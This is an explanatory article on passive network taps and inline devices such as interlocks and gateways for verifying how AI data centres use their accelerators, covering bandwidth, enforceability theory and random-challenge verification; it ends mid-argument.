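# Passive and Inline Hardware Monitoring of AI Accelerator Traffic

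## How data move through an AI data centre, and what a monitor would be for

Hardware monitoring of AI accelerator traffic is a proposed way of checking how a data centre uses its AI chips. Devices on the cables between the chips, or on the cables that leave the building, would record the passing data, and in some designs could also hold the data back. An outside party could then test the data centre owner's claims, such as "these chips only answer users' questions". Recorders of this kind are already used in finance. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, an April 2026 research note by nacicankaya, reports that Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange, has dozens of them on its trading network. For AI data centres, the idea exists mostly in design papers from 2025 and 2026, and most of their numbers are estimates.

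Much of the interest in these monitors comes from people who think about arms control. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that states may refuse to limit their own AI work if they cannot tell whether rivals are doing the same. It sets out six largely independent ways of checking, which are devices that intercept data between chips, security features in the chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews and espionage. The reason to start with hardware, according to *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues), is that chips are physical objects, so it is easier to place controls on them than on data or algorithms.

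### The parts of a cluster

An accelerator is a chip, such as a GPU or Google's TPU, that does most of the arithmetic in training and running AI models. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it hold the data it is working on. An ordinary processor, the CPU, manages a few accelerators, loading their data and sending them kernels, the small programs they run. In most servers the CPU reaches the accelerators over PCIe, a standard bus that also connects the network cards.

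Accelerators also have short, very fast links to one another, which Nvidia sells under the name NVLink. The accelerators that share such links form a scale-up domain. A common example is Nvidia's NVL72 rack, described in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025). Each tray of the Blackwell version holds four GPUs, two CPUs and four network cards. NVLink connects every tray to a set of switches in the same rack, so each of the 72 GPUs has a fast path to all the others. These links are copper, which is cheap but only works at such speeds over a few metres. Longer links use optical fibre, which runs from the network cards to the switches of the "backend" network that joins racks together. A "frontend" network leads to the internet, and a small management network carries readings on the physical state of the machines.

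Engineers sort this traffic by direction. North-south traffic passes between the data centre and the outside world: users' requests, the answers, and administrators' commands. East-west traffic stays inside, between accelerators or between accelerators and storage. The physical networks do not always match this division. Some operators give storage its own network, while others run it over the same switches as the frontend, and nacicankaya warns that no standard layout exists. Scale-up domains also vary in size. The Nvidia rack's has 72 accelerators, while Google's can exceed 9,000.

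### One training step

Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion weights (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), on 16,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs. At two bytes each, the weights fill 810 GB, but even Nvidia's newest GPU has only 288 GB of memory. Training software therefore spreads a large model's weights over a group of accelerators and runs many such groups side by side, each with a full copy of the model and its own share of the training text.

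A training step begins when a batch of text travels from storage to the servers and crosses the PCIe bus into the accelerators' memory. The CPU sends the kernels over the same bus. Each accelerator reads its part of the weights from HBM and computes activations, which are the output of one layer of the model and the input to the next. If the next layer is on another accelerator, the activations travel there over NVLink. After the last layer, the software compares the model's predictions with the real text and works backwards through the layers to find a gradient for each weight. The gradient gives the direction and size of the correction to that weight.

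Each copy of the model has processed different text and so has different gradients, which the copies must average before changing any weights. The backend network is so large because of this exchange, called the "all-reduce", which involves tens or even hundreds of scale-up groups in a big run. Gradients leave through the network cards, cross the switches and return combined. The accelerators then update their weights, and the next step starts. The software also periodically writes a checkpoint, a full copy of the weights, to storage.

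Hardly any of this traffic needs to leave the building. The operator sends in commands, receives progress readings, and may want to move the finished weights elsewhere when training ends. The exception is a training run that spans several sites, because gradients have to cross the boundary of each one. Harack and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that such runs will become practical with little loss of efficiency.

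### One chatbot request

A chatbot request starts and finishes at the edge of the data centre. The prompt arrives over one of the building's fibre uplinks, and the frontend network takes it to a server, where the CPU splits it into tokens, the word fragments that language models work with. The tokens then go to the accelerators, which already hold the model's weights because the server loaded them from storage when the service started.

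The accelerators first process the whole prompt at once, in a phase called prefill. This produces a key-value cache, which stores intermediate results so that the model doesn't have to reprocess the conversation for every new token. In the next phase, decoding, the model produces its answer one token at a time, and for each token the accelerators read the weights and the cache from memory again. The Chinese developer DeepSeek runs prefill and decoding on separate groups of servers, so in its data centres the cache has to cross the internal network in the middle of a request. Each token leaves through the frontend network, typically 10 to 100 milliseconds after the previous one.

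### The bandwidth ladder

Bandwidth falls as data move farther from the accelerator's arithmetic units. For the H100, Petrie and Aarne give about 3 terabytes per second (TB/s) between the accelerator and its memory, 900 gigabytes per second (GB/s) over NVLink, and 128 GB/s over PCIe on the way to the wider network.

Nvidia's current system is the Vera Rubin NVL72, in full production as of November 2026. The memory and NVLink figures below for its Rubin GPU come from Nvidia's product page, and the PCIe figure comes from Nvidia's technical article on the platform. All are the manufacturer's maximum rates per GPU, not measurements from a working cluster. The NVLink and PCIe figures are totals for both directions.

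| Link | Main traffic | H100 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | Weights, activations, gradients, key-value cache | about 3 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s |
| NVLink | Activations, gradients | 0.9 TB/s | 3 TB/s |
| PCIe | Training text, kernels, prompts, answers | 0.128 TB/s | 0.256 TB/s |

Older pages list higher bandwidths for Rubin. The technical article, for example, lists 22 TB/s for memory and 3.6 TB/s for NVLink. Nvidia has since lowered both, as Amir (2026) reported at the end of October in *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware*. The reduced memory figure is close to the 19.6 TB/s that Windows Report's *NVIDIA Reportedly Reduces Rubin HBM4 Bandwidth Target Amid Supply Constraints* gives for AMD's competing MI455X.

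The PCIe bus is an inconvenient place to monitor traffic, even though its bandwidth has only doubled since the H100 while memory bandwidth has grown more than sixfold. In the Vera Rubin system, the CPU also has a direct 1.8 TB/s chip-to-chip link to the GPUs, and a monitor on the PCIe bus alone would miss any data sent over it. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* notes that this link is seven times faster than PCIe. The network cards also have more bandwidth than the bus, at 0.45 TB/s for each Rubin GPU.

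### Why so little crosses the edge

Data rates are much lower at the bottom of the hierarchy. nacicankaya considers a standard unit of 32 servers with 256 H100-class GPUs, all serving a chatbot. DeepSeek reported that each decoding server in its own service produces about 14,800 output tokens per second. If the unit keeps DeepSeek's ratio of prefill to decoding, 26 of the 32 servers generate text, producing roughly 385,000 tokens per second in total.

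A token does not travel alone. In OpenAI's streaming format it comes wrapped in an identifier, a timestamp, the name of the model and so on, and the single word "Hello" takes up 228 characters. Rounding up to 250 bytes per token gives

385,000 tokens/s × 250 bytes ≈ 96 MB/s ≈ 0.77 Gb/s.

An ordinary office network link could carry the flow at the edge. The memories of the same 256 GPUs can deliver about 768 TB/s, eight million times as much. If half of the unit's top-level switches connect it to its neighbours, those links can carry 204.8 terabits per second (Tb/s, with eight bits to the byte), about 266,000 times the flow at the edge. Comparing capacity with average load is slightly unfair, but no realistic correction would close a gap of that size.

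The 0.77 Gb/s is a design estimate based on one throughput figure from a deployed service. DeepSeek's servers used the H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with about half the NVLink bandwidth, so other hardware could achieve higher throughput. Newer hardware certainly should, since NVIDIA advertises up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt for Vera Rubin as for its previous rack. The estimate also covers only text, so images, video, uploaded datasets and software updates would add to it.

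The estimate could be far too low, though, and the traffic leaving the site would still be small. Scaled up to 200,000 GPUs, it comes to about 600 Gb/s for the whole data centre, less than the 800 Gb/s that one fast network card can handle. Even if the true figure were a hundred times higher, a margin that nacicankaya allows for, the site would send out 60 Tb/s, under a third of what a single 256-GPU unit can exchange with the units around it. The edge is the cheapest place to monitor, and it is also informative because everything the operator asks of the accelerators, and everything it gets back, has to cross it at some point.

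### Who checks whom, and for what

The operator runs the data centre and has to show that it keeps the rules, and the verifier checks that it does. Research papers usually call them Prover and Verifier. They might be a company and its national regulator, or two rival states that each play both roles. Neither side trusts the other. The operator wants to keep its weights, code and customers' data secret, and the verifier wants to be sure that no work bypasses the monitor.

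In the usual arrangement, the operator declares what its chips are doing and the verifier compares the declaration with the record. Baker and colleagues divide this into confirming that the declared uses obey the rules and confirming that there are no undeclared uses. A traffic monitor can help with both, but only in data centres the verifier knows about. Finding secret ones is a task for intelligence services and whistleblowers.

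What the monitor has to look for depends on the rule. The designs mostly have one or more of these in mind:

- No undeclared training. The operator has to report large training runs. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a developer that claims to use 80% of its computing power for answering users and 20% for training, when in fact the whole facility is working on one big run. Gradients between servers, or unexpected checkpoints on their way to storage, could give it away.
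- Inference only. The data centre may run finished models ("inference") but may not train any. This is stricter than a duty to declare, and in one way simpler to check, since no gradient traffic is legitimate.
- A cap on cluster size. Only a limited number of accelerators may work on the same task. Here it matters which accelerators exchange data, and how much, more than what the data contain.
- Licensed use. Accelerators keep working only while they hold a valid permit, which an authority might renew every three months, say. Harack and colleagues also list licences for training or running one particular model.
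- No export of model weights. The weights must stay in the data centre, whether the person trying to remove them is a thief or the operator. Anyone with a copy has the model, so this rule is about the outward flow at the edge.

A few technical terms come up in nearly every design. A hash is a short fingerprint of a piece of data. Any change to the data changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly work out the data from the hash, so a verifier can hold hashes as evidence while the operator keeps the data. Encryption scrambles data so that nobody, including the monitor, can read them without the right key. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that hides its data and keys even from the machine's owner.

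The designs differ on where to place the monitor. nacicankaya would copy a sample of the light from the fibres between accelerators, and put a device that can delay and clean the traffic only at the edge. Petrie and Aarne favour an "interlock", a component on the path by which data and instructions reach the accelerator. Copying the traffic does little to disturb a very expensive network, but it cannot stop a forbidden transfer. A device in the path can, though a fault in it can also stop all other traffic. The question for each rule is therefore whether the monitor should copy the traffic or sit in its path.

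## What counts as passive and what counts as inline

People who write about AI verification use the word "tap" loosely. nacicankaya defines network taps as devices that mirror traffic without disrupting it, but then includes "active" taps that take the traffic in, hold it for a moment and send it on. Baker and colleagues list flexHEG, the scheme to which Petrie and Aarne's interlock belongs, as a kind of network tap, although an interlock can block traffic. A verifier therefore can't go by the name of a device, and has to ask two questions about it:

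1. Must the traffic pass through it to reach its destination?
2. Can it withhold or change the traffic?

A passive tap works from a copy of the traffic, so it cannot delay, alter or drop the original, which arrives whether or not the tap is switched on. An inline device can do all three, because traffic reaches its destination only if the device forwards it.

Here, a signal "passes through" a component only if the component takes it in and sends out a new one, so light that merely crosses a piece of glass doesn't count. "Must" means that the traffic has no other route. A device is inline only for such traffic, so depending on the wiring, it may be inline for one kind of traffic and irrelevant to another. "Can" refers to what the hardware is able to do, whatever its current settings. A gateway configured to let everything through is still inline, because someone could reconfigure it.

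### Copying light

Optical fibre carries data as rapid changes in the brightness of a laser beam. To copy this signal, an engineer cuts the fibre and inserts an optical splitter, which has one input and two outputs. To make a fused splitter, the manufacturer melts two fibres together side by side and stretches the joint until some light leaks from one into the other, with the shape of the joint determining how much. nacicankaya considers splits of 90/10 and 95/5, in which the larger share continues to the original receiver and the smaller share travels through a second fibre to the monitor.

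Each branch carries the full signal, but with less light. The splitter has no power supply or software, and it cannot select some packets (the small units in which networks send data) and leave others. It affects the original signal only by reducing the light that reaches the receiver, and some links can't work with that loss. The monitor must recover the data from a tenth or a twentieth of the light.

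A splitter works in both directions, so a laser at the monitor's end could in principle send light back into the live fibre. An optical isolator prevents this by letting light through in only one direction. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) combines the two parts so that one side can watch a link without being able to interfere with it. The optics enforce this limit rather than software, so even the tap's owner cannot use the tap to alter the original signal. (The paper's first author also wrote the nacicankaya research note, so the two sources are not independent.)

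At the end of the second fibre, a receiver turns the light back into bits. A field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture, then finds the packet boundaries, adds timestamps and computes hashes. The FPGA has to separate each packet's contents from its header, the addressing information at the front. Operators rarely keep headers for long, and nobody can check a hash that covers the headers once they are deleted. nacicankaya would therefore hash only the contents, or have someone store the headers too.

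A tap can also leave most of the traffic it receives unprocessed, because it is off the path. For the busy links between groups of 256 GPUs, nacicankaya proposes a splitter on every fibre and an optical switch that connects one randomly chosen fibre at a time to the processors. An inline device could also inspect only a sample, but it would still have to forward the rest of the traffic at full speed.

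### Copying packets in a switch

A network switch reads the address on each incoming packet and sends the packet out through the right port. Many switches can also send a copy through an extra port, called a mirror port, where network staff attach a recorder to find faults. This method needs no splitter and works equally well on copper and fibre, but the switch makes copies only if someone has configured it to.

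### Why copper cannot be split

The copper links inside racks have no equivalent of the glass splitter. The newest of these links carry 224 gigabits per second on each lane. They use four voltage levels, each representing two bits, and the voltage can change 112 billion times a second. According to nacicankaya, the signal can lose up to 45 decibels on the way, which leaves about one part in 30,000 of its power. The signal arrives faint, with neighbouring symbols overlapping, and the receiving chip needs heavy signal processing to recover the data.

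Attaching a second wire would draw power from this signal and reflect some of it back along the line, distorting it further. A copper tap therefore needs powered electronics to turn the waveform into bits, as a receiver does, before it can copy them. There are two practical places to do this.

One place to copy traffic is inside a switch, where the bits already exist in digital form. nacicankaya's "Tapswitch" is a modified switch chip, for example a version of Nvidia's NVSwitch, with extra circuits that copy a sample of the traffic to a monitoring output. These circuits would take up about as little of the chip as the test circuits that manufacturers already include, and would not delay the original traffic. But only the switch's manufacturer could add them.

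The other is a retimer, a chip that recovers the bits from a weakened signal and resends them as a clean one. Engineers already use retimers to extend copper links. A retimer briefly holds the data a monitor needs, but standard models have no output for a copy, so the manufacturer would have to add one. Retimers for 224-gigabit lanes are very new. In April 2026, nacicankaya expected one, Credo's Blue Heron, to enter production in the third quarter of that year.

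The proposed Tapswitch would replace a piece of network equipment with one that has an additional function, while the proposed retimer would be a "bump in the wire", an added part that leaves the existing equipment in place. In general, nacicankaya expects added parts to be more practical in the near term because they disrupt less. On copper, that advantage is smaller than it looks because either approach needs a chip company's cooperation.

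### The interlock

The interlock is the inline design for AI chips that has been described in the most detail. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposed placing a secure processor between each accelerator and everything outside it. All data entering or leaving the accelerator would pass through buffers, small memories that hold data in transit, which the secure processor could access.

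The 2025 version by Petrie and Aarne divides the job between an interlock, which sits on the data path, and a guarantee processor, which reads measurements and checks them against a rule. The guarantee processor is a small chip, simple enough for outsiders to audit. Data or instructions bound for the accelerator arrive in the interlock's buffer, where the guarantee processor reads what it needs. The interlock then passes the data or instructions on, encrypts them or holds them back.

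In Petrie and colleagues' scheme for capping the size of training runs, for example, each secure processor counts the operations that went into an intermediate result and sends the count with the result to the next accelerator. When an accelerator is about to combine results from several others, its secure processor adds up their counts. If the total would exceed the cap, the processor withholds permission and the accelerator does not carry out the instruction.

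Dividing the work this way helps because the interlock has to keep up with all the traffic, while the guarantee processor only has to keep up with the checks. Petrie and Aarne suggest the processor should be able to repeat the work of one of the 192 main computing blocks on an Nvidia Blackwell chip, or about half a percent of the chip's computing power. Ideally, the processor would have access to a simple part of the path, such as the buffer, and control the encryption circuits, without having to manage the flow of data.

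Petrie and Aarne also mention an easier version, in which the interlock does no encryption and the guarantee processor can just read the buffer. Unless the designers also provide a way to hold back the buffer's contents, this version sits inline but can only record, not enforce anything.

The interlock treats the accelerator as a black box, so the guarantee processor evaluates it by its inputs and outputs. The interlock's designers can therefore monitor a new accelerator without knowing how it works or persuading the manufacturer to reveal this. The approach also suits AI clusters, where any single accelerator appears to be doing ordinary matrix multiplication and the flow of data between accelerators shows what they are computing together. However, the verifier has to infer what happens inside the box. Petrie and Aarne would partly address this by also letting the interlock read the accelerator's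 memory.

They list four places where an interlock could sit:

- On the accelerator's die, the piece of silicon that holds its circuits. An attacker would find it very hard to tamper with signals that never leave the chip. Nobody could divert chips from the factory before the monitor goes in, either, because the same manufacturing mask prints both. But the surrounding design is secret, which makes outside audits difficult.
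- On a chiplet, a small separate chip close to the die. Its designers could publish its circuits without revealing the accelerator's, but space is just as tight.
- In the high-bandwidth memory. All leading accelerators use this memory, and it varies less from one type to another than most other parts do. Petrie, in *Guaranteeable Memory*, places an open-source chiplet beneath the memory stacks, where it observes memory traffic directly. It could take snapshots of the memory or recheck random parts of a computation.
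- In a separate relay or switch on the network. This is the easiest place to add a component, and the traffic is lightest there, but data that move only between an accelerator and its own memory never reach it.

An interlock closer to the arithmetic can observe more but has to be faster. Ansari (2026) surveys 20 proposed mechanisms in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and calls the performance overhead of mediating all of a chip's traffic an open engineering question that published work has not addressed. Ansari adds that putting enforcement in one guarantee processor makes it easier to protect physically but creates a single point of failure.

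### The network card as a retrofit

Nobody can add a chiplet to an accelerator after it leaves the factory, so for existing machines Petrie and Aarne suggest modifying or replacing the server's network card. Modern cards already contain programmable processors and encryption circuits, and they are simpler than CPUs, so an attacker has fewer ways to compromise them. They are also replaceable, and Amazon already fits its own cards in Nvidia's NVL72 racks. The main obstacle is that the largest cloud companies have built their own network hardware and procedures for setting up clusters. Replacing these with a flexHEG version would probably be possible, but costly.

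The card is a weaker interlock than one that controls the only way into the accelerator. It is the only path from the server to the network, but the kernels the CPU launches and the activations sent over NVLink never pass through it. A forbidden computation within one rack might therefore send nothing through a card, although a forbidden transfer between racks would have to cross one.

Cloud companies already use network cards as checkpoints. *SADRA* (2026), a design for controlling access in data centres that keep processors and memory in separate units, puts its checks on programmable network cards and cites Amazon's Nitro and Nvidia's BlueField as deployed precedents. According to the paper, such cards have two properties that security engineers want in a checkpoint. Every remote request triggers the check, and the host computer cannot tamper with it. Requests that stay inside the server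 do not trigger the check.

Nitro is the best-documented example. Every virtual server that AWS, Amazon's cloud business, has launched in its EC2 service since the beginning of 2018 is based on it. AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* explains that customers' programs run on the main circuit board, while the network and storage connections run on separate cards with their own processors and firmware (built-in software). Customers' programs can reach the outside network only through these cards, even when a customer rents a whole machine and controls everything on the main board. The cards also encrypt traffic between newer servers with keys that neither the customer's code nor Amazon's staff can read.

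Amazon's use of inline cards shows that they can work in a very large commercial service, even when the user of the main board is untrusted. But Amazon designs, installs, updates and guards the cards, so the party that relies on them also has physical control of them. Its experience therefore doesn't show that such a card could withstand tampering by the building's owner. In an AI agreement, the verifier would depend on a card inside the operator's server, and would need a secure enclosure or something similar to protect it.

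### Cases that test the definitions

Several proposed devices are neither clearly passive nor clearly inline. The table shows how the two questions apply to them, and includes the optical splitter, the interlock and the network card for comparison.

| Component | Must the traffic pass through it? | Can it withhold or change the traffic? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor behind an optical splitter | No | No | Passive |
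| Interlock that controls its buffer | Yes | Yes | Inline |
| Network card with checking logic | Yes, between server and network | Yes | Inline for that traffic only |
| Retimer that only copies | Yes | Not by design, but a fault can stop or corrupt it | Inline, used as a recorder |
| Gateway that delays everything and blocks nothing | Yes | Yes | Inline |
| Processor reading memory over PCIe | No | No, if it has read access only | Neither; a memory reader |
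| Management controller that can cut power | No | Only by stopping the whole server | Neither; an off switch |
| Monitor on a switch's mirror port | No | No | Passive, with a copy the operator controls |

The copying retimer has the drawbacks of an inline device and few of the benefits. It retransmits every bit, so if it fails, the link fails. Yet it has no logic for recognising a forbidden transfer and gives the verifier only a record. The Tapswitch, by contrast, adds circuits to a switch that the traffic had to pass through anyway. These circuits copy data to one side of the main path, so a fault in them need not interrupt the traffic.

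The delaying gateway proposed by Cankaya and colleagues would sit where traffic enters and leaves the data centre. It briefly stores all packets, releases them on a fixed schedule and overwrites some header fields to remove hidden channels. It does not filter packets by their contents, so if the operator sends out a stolen model, the gateway forwards it on schedule and keeps a hash for later checking. It is still inline by both questions, because a device that can hold a packet for a few milliseconds can physically hold it indefinitely. With new rules and a way to apply them in time, the gateway could block traffic from the same position on the wire.

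A processor that reads memory over PCIe fetches data itself instead of copying traffic. It uses direct memory access, a standard feature that lets one device read another's memory without going through the CPU's software. Petrie and Aarne note that each tray of an NVL72 rack has eight PCIe slots for drives, some of which may be free, and that Nvidia supports this kind of access by third-party devices. However, the response to the processor's request travels through several other components, so a skilled operator might be able to forge it. Nvidia's current confidential computing mode, which relies on a trusted execution environment, also blocks such reads. The "no" in the table applies only if the processor can't write to memory. Petrie and colleagues would like their secure processor to write as well, for instance to set a model's random starting weights, which would let it change what the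 accelerator computes without being on any traffic path.

The management controller is a small computer that supervises a server and can, for example, read its power consumption or restart it. In NVL72 racks it sits on a plug-in module, which a verifier could replace fairly easily. Petrie and Aarne warn that its position off the main data path makes its readings easier to fake. The controller can also intervene, but only crudely. Petrie and colleagues count throttling an accelerator's power as a way to enforce rules, alongside cutting its communications, but a controller that switches off a server stops permitted work as well as forbidden work. AWS's Nitro system already uses a similar control. According to AWS, Nitro's security chip holds the main processors in reset until the system has checked their firmware. The chip therefore controls whether the server starts, but not which packets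 it sends afterwards.

A mirror port setup has both an inline and a passive component. The switch is inline and belongs to the operator, while the verifier's monitor connects to a side port and is passive. In the table, this setup looks almost the same as a monitor behind a splitter, but a splitter sends the monitor a fixed share of all the light, while a mirror port sends whatever traffic the switch is configured to copy. An operator could leave out one port or one type of packet, and the monitor would receive a record that looks complete but isn't. An overloaded mirror port can also lose packets even if the operator is honest. Before relying on the copy, a verifier would need control over the switch's settings, or a splitter on some of the same links for comparison.

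## Detecting a breach and preventing one

A passive tap can show that an operator has broken a rule. An inline device may be able to stop the breach, but only for some rules. Since the 1970s, computer scientists have studied which rules can be enforced this way, mainly for programs on a single computer, and much of what they found also applies to data centres.

### Which rules a monitor can enforce

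In 1972 James Anderson described the "reference monitor" in a planning study for the US Air Force. This component checks every attempt by a program to use data or equipment, and refuses the forbidden ones. It has to be tamper-proof, impossible to bypass, and small enough to test thoroughly. Petrie and Aarne's interlock follows the same pattern, with a small, auditable guarantee processor.

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), asked which rules even a perfectly built monitor could enforce. He considered monitors that follow a system step by step and halt it when the next step would break the rule. Such a monitor has a record of the past, but no information about what the system will do later or might have done in other circumstances. An enforceable rule must therefore have three features:

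- The monitor can tell whether a run of the system obeys the rule from that run alone.
- Once a run has broken the rule, nothing that happens later can put it right.
- Every breach shows after a finite number of steps.

Computer scientists call such rules safety properties, a term that has nothing to do with AI safety. In symbols, let P be the set of permitted runs. If a run σ is not in P, there must be a step i such that

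σ[..i]τ ∉ P for every continuation τ,

where σ[..i] means the first i steps of σ.

One of Schneider's examples is a rule that a program may not send messages after reading a file. The monitor only has to record whether the program has read a file. If so, the monitor halts the program at its first attempt to send a message. A cap on training computation has the same form, because the breach occurs at the operation that takes the running total over the cap.

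A ban on exporting model weights is harder to enforce. Taken literally, it forbids any information about the weights from leaving the building. Schneider explains that no monitor of this kind can enforce such a rule on information flow exactly, because a single run does not show whether information has flowed. A chatbot's answer reveals something about the weights if different weights would have produced a different answer. They usually would, so the literal rule would ban the chatbot. In practice a monitor has to enforce a substitute, such as a cap on outgoing bandwidth. Schneider warns that a substitute stricter than the original rule also forbids harmless behaviour, and in the extreme case forbids everything.

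Deadlines cause a different problem, because a monitor can't stop the clock. If an operator must report every training run within 30 days, the rule is a safety property, since the breach happens at a definite moment, when day 30 ends without a report. The monitor still can't prevent that breach. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) therefore distinguishes controllable events, which a monitor can block, from events it can only observe. In the paper's example, a system can refuse all logins for three units of time after a failure, because it controls logins, but it can't ensure that every request gets a response within three units. The reporting rule becomes enforceable if it instead forbids the accelerators to work after day 30 unless the report has arrived, as expiring licences do.

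Schneider's monitor can only halt a system. Basin and colleagues recount that Ligatti and others later studied monitors that can also suppress and insert actions. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker called these "edit automata" and proved that they can enforce some rules that are not safety properties. Suppose every outgoing file needs a permit, which may arrive after the file. A monitor that can only halt must stop the transfer at the first packet, even if the permit is on its way. An edit automaton can hold the packets back and release them once the permit arrives.

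### Where taps and inline devices fit

A passive tap observes all traffic without being able to control it. On its own, it can detect a breach but cannot enforce any rule, even if the people reading its record understand every byte.

An inline device makes the traffic on its path controllable. The interlock works like Schneider's monitor when it withholds an instruction, and like an edit automaton when it buffers data until the guarantee processor has finished a check. Cankaya and colleagues' delaying gateway also edits traffic. Both devices can control what happens inside an accelerator only through what goes in and comes out.

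The theory ignores the practical limit on how long a monitor can take to decide. In the mathematical model, the system waits before each step for the monitor's decision, which may take any finite amount of time. Accelerators waiting for gradients would sit idle during that delay. Basin and colleagues also require a monitor to stop every forbidden run and no permitted one. A device that infers the type of work from traffic patterns will sometimes miss forbidden runs and sometimes stop permitted ones.

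### Commit, challenge and replay

Passive designs aim to produce evidence that the operator cannot change afterwards. Cankaya and colleagues describe a procedure for the links at the edge of a data centre. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, extends it into a complete system in a working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Both are designs on paper. For a chatbot request, the procedure would go as follows:

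1. Record. The tap copies everything on the link, including the request and the answer, without trying to pick out individual requests.
2. Commit. The tap computes a hash for each group of packets and sends only the hashes to the verifier. The operator gets the same hashes and recomputes them from its own copy of the traffic, to confirm that the tap has sent nothing else.
3. Timestamp. Both sides note when each hash arrives. The tap does not send the time itself, because someone could hide information in the last digits of a precise timestamp.
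4. Store. The operator keeps the original data, along with a manifest that lists what each stretch of hashes is supposed to contain.
5. Challenge. Later, perhaps months later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random.
6. Produce. The operator delivers the data behind those hashes to a secure facility, where computers hash the data again and compare the results.
7. Replay. The facility runs the declared model on the recorded input and checks whether it produces the recorded output. It can then check whether the work was permitted.
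8. Report. The facility releases a verdict, and the data stay inside.

The hash commits the operator to one record before the operator knows which part the verifier will check. Finding other data with the same hash is infeasible, so the operator can't substitute a more favorable record after receiving a challenge.

The two sides have to agree on how many packets go into each hash. Cankaya and colleagues give an example with 150 packets per hash and one token per packet. If one answer has 120 tokens and the next has 70, the first hash covers all of the first answer and 30 tokens of the second. If that hash is challenged, the operator has to produce both prompts and both answers. Larger groups mean fewer hashes to store but more work to replay. If one hash covered a month of traffic, the operator would have to replay the whole month to meet a single challenge.

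Replay is difficult because accelerators round their intermediate results, and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the rounding. Cankaya proposes that the operator log the chip model, the exact weights, the software versions, how the work was split between chips and how many requests were processed together. Only the last of these changes from moment to moment. The facility could then use fast commercial accelerators for the replay even if nobody fully trusts them. A small, simple computer would give them the input and compare their output with the recorded one, which it would withhold so that a compromised accelerator couldn't just return it.

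Cankaya distinguishes between several ways a challenge can fail. If the data are missing or do not match the hash, the operator has failed outright. If the replay gives a different output, the operator may have lied about the work or there may have been a technical fault, so the two sides investigate. The facility would contain computers that the different parties trust separately. If these computers disagree, the facility releases no verdict and both sides investigate the disagreement.

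### What random challenges can show

Nobody could afford to replay everything, so the verifier relies on sampling. Suppose the operator has misreported a fraction p of its records. One random challenge misses the false records with probability 1 − p, and k independent challenges all miss them with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability of catching at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k.

Cankaya and colleagues give an example in which 0.1% of records are false and the verifier makes 3,200 challenges. The probability that every challenge misses the false records is 0.999^3200, or about 0.04, so the verifier has about a 96% chance of finding at least one. The formula does not include the total amount of traffic, so 3,200 challenges work as well for a million accelerators as for a thousand.

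The table gives the probability of at least one hit for other values.

| Challenges | 1% of records false | 0.1% false | 0.01% false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% | 1% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 9.5% |
| 3,200 | over 99.9% | 96% | 27% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 63% |

These percentages assume that the verifier chooses records at random after receiving the hashes, that the hashes cover all the traffic, and that every false record fails when the facility checks it. If the checks expose only half of the false records, the verifier needs about twice as many challenges. The formula also gives every record equal weight, so an operator could reduce its risk of detection by concentrating a violation in a few records.

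Even a perfect result shows only that the declared work took place. Cankaya and colleagues rule out other work by arguing that the cluster would not have had the time or spare computing power for it. The verifier therefore also needs a good estimate of the cluster's capacity. If the declared work accounts for 70% of that capacity, the other 30% remains unexplained no matter how many challenges the operator passes.

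Honest errors also cause mismatches. If faults corrupt 0.1% of an honest operator's records, 3,200 challenges will find about three mismatches, as many as if the operator were cheating at the same rate. Cankaya points out that a failed hash doesn't show whether cheating or a cosmic ray caused it, so the 96% figure is the chance of finding a mismatch, which is weaker than proving a violation. If the verifier treats every fault as a violation, the agreement will soon collapse, but if it accepts every excuse, cheating becomes safer. He therefore wants tests before deployment to establish the usual rate of false alarms, and an agreed procedure, which does not yet exist, for disclosing more when a mismatch occurs.

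### Operators who hide and operators who don't

A detector deters only those who mind getting caught. Security researchers call someone who cheats only if detection is unlikely a covert adversary. Cankaya takes the idea from Aumann and Lindell, and states the condition for deterrence as

probability of detection × cost of getting caught > expected gain from cheating.

To deter a breach, the penalty has to be only slightly larger than the gain if the chance of detection is 96%, but more than ten times the gain if it is 9.5%.

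An attacker who doesn't care about discovery can keep trying until one attempt succeeds. A covert adversary has to stay hidden every time, so the verifier can add independent checks until cheating is no longer worth the risk. Cankaya would also let the verifier re-examine stored records with new software, so an operator would have to fool future checks as well as today's.

An overt adversary breaks the rules openly. Petrie and Aarne expect companies under domestic regulation to be covert adversaries, and compare them to Volkswagen, where dozens of employees helped cheat on emissions tests. States that accept verification are also covert adversaries, though with far greater resources, because a state that planned to cheat openly would have no use for verification. But an agreement meant to restrain states even after they change their minds may face overt adversaries, who could put thousands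 of experts to work on disabling the controls.

An overt adversary can refuse to answer challenges. Baker and colleagues note that the other side can then presume a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation, so verification still works, but the adversary can continue its work. Petrie and Aarne make a similar distinction for secure enclosures. Verification needs only an enclosure that reveals tampering, while guarantees about future use need one that permanently disables the accelerator before an attacker can get past the controls. An inline device in an ordinary enclosure would therefore not stop an overt adversary for long.

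The deterrence condition's last term is also weak. If a government believed that a few months' lead in AI would be decisive, the gain might exceed any available penalty. Such a government would hide the breach only until it had what it needed.

### Does enforcement need an inline device?

For cases like this, it is tempting to conclude that only an inline device will do. The argument goes roughly like this:

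1. To enforce a rule is to stop breaches of it, and discovering them afterwards is not enough.
2. The forbidden activities, such as training on thousands of accelerators, need data to move between machines.
3. To stop these activities, something has to hold back the data.
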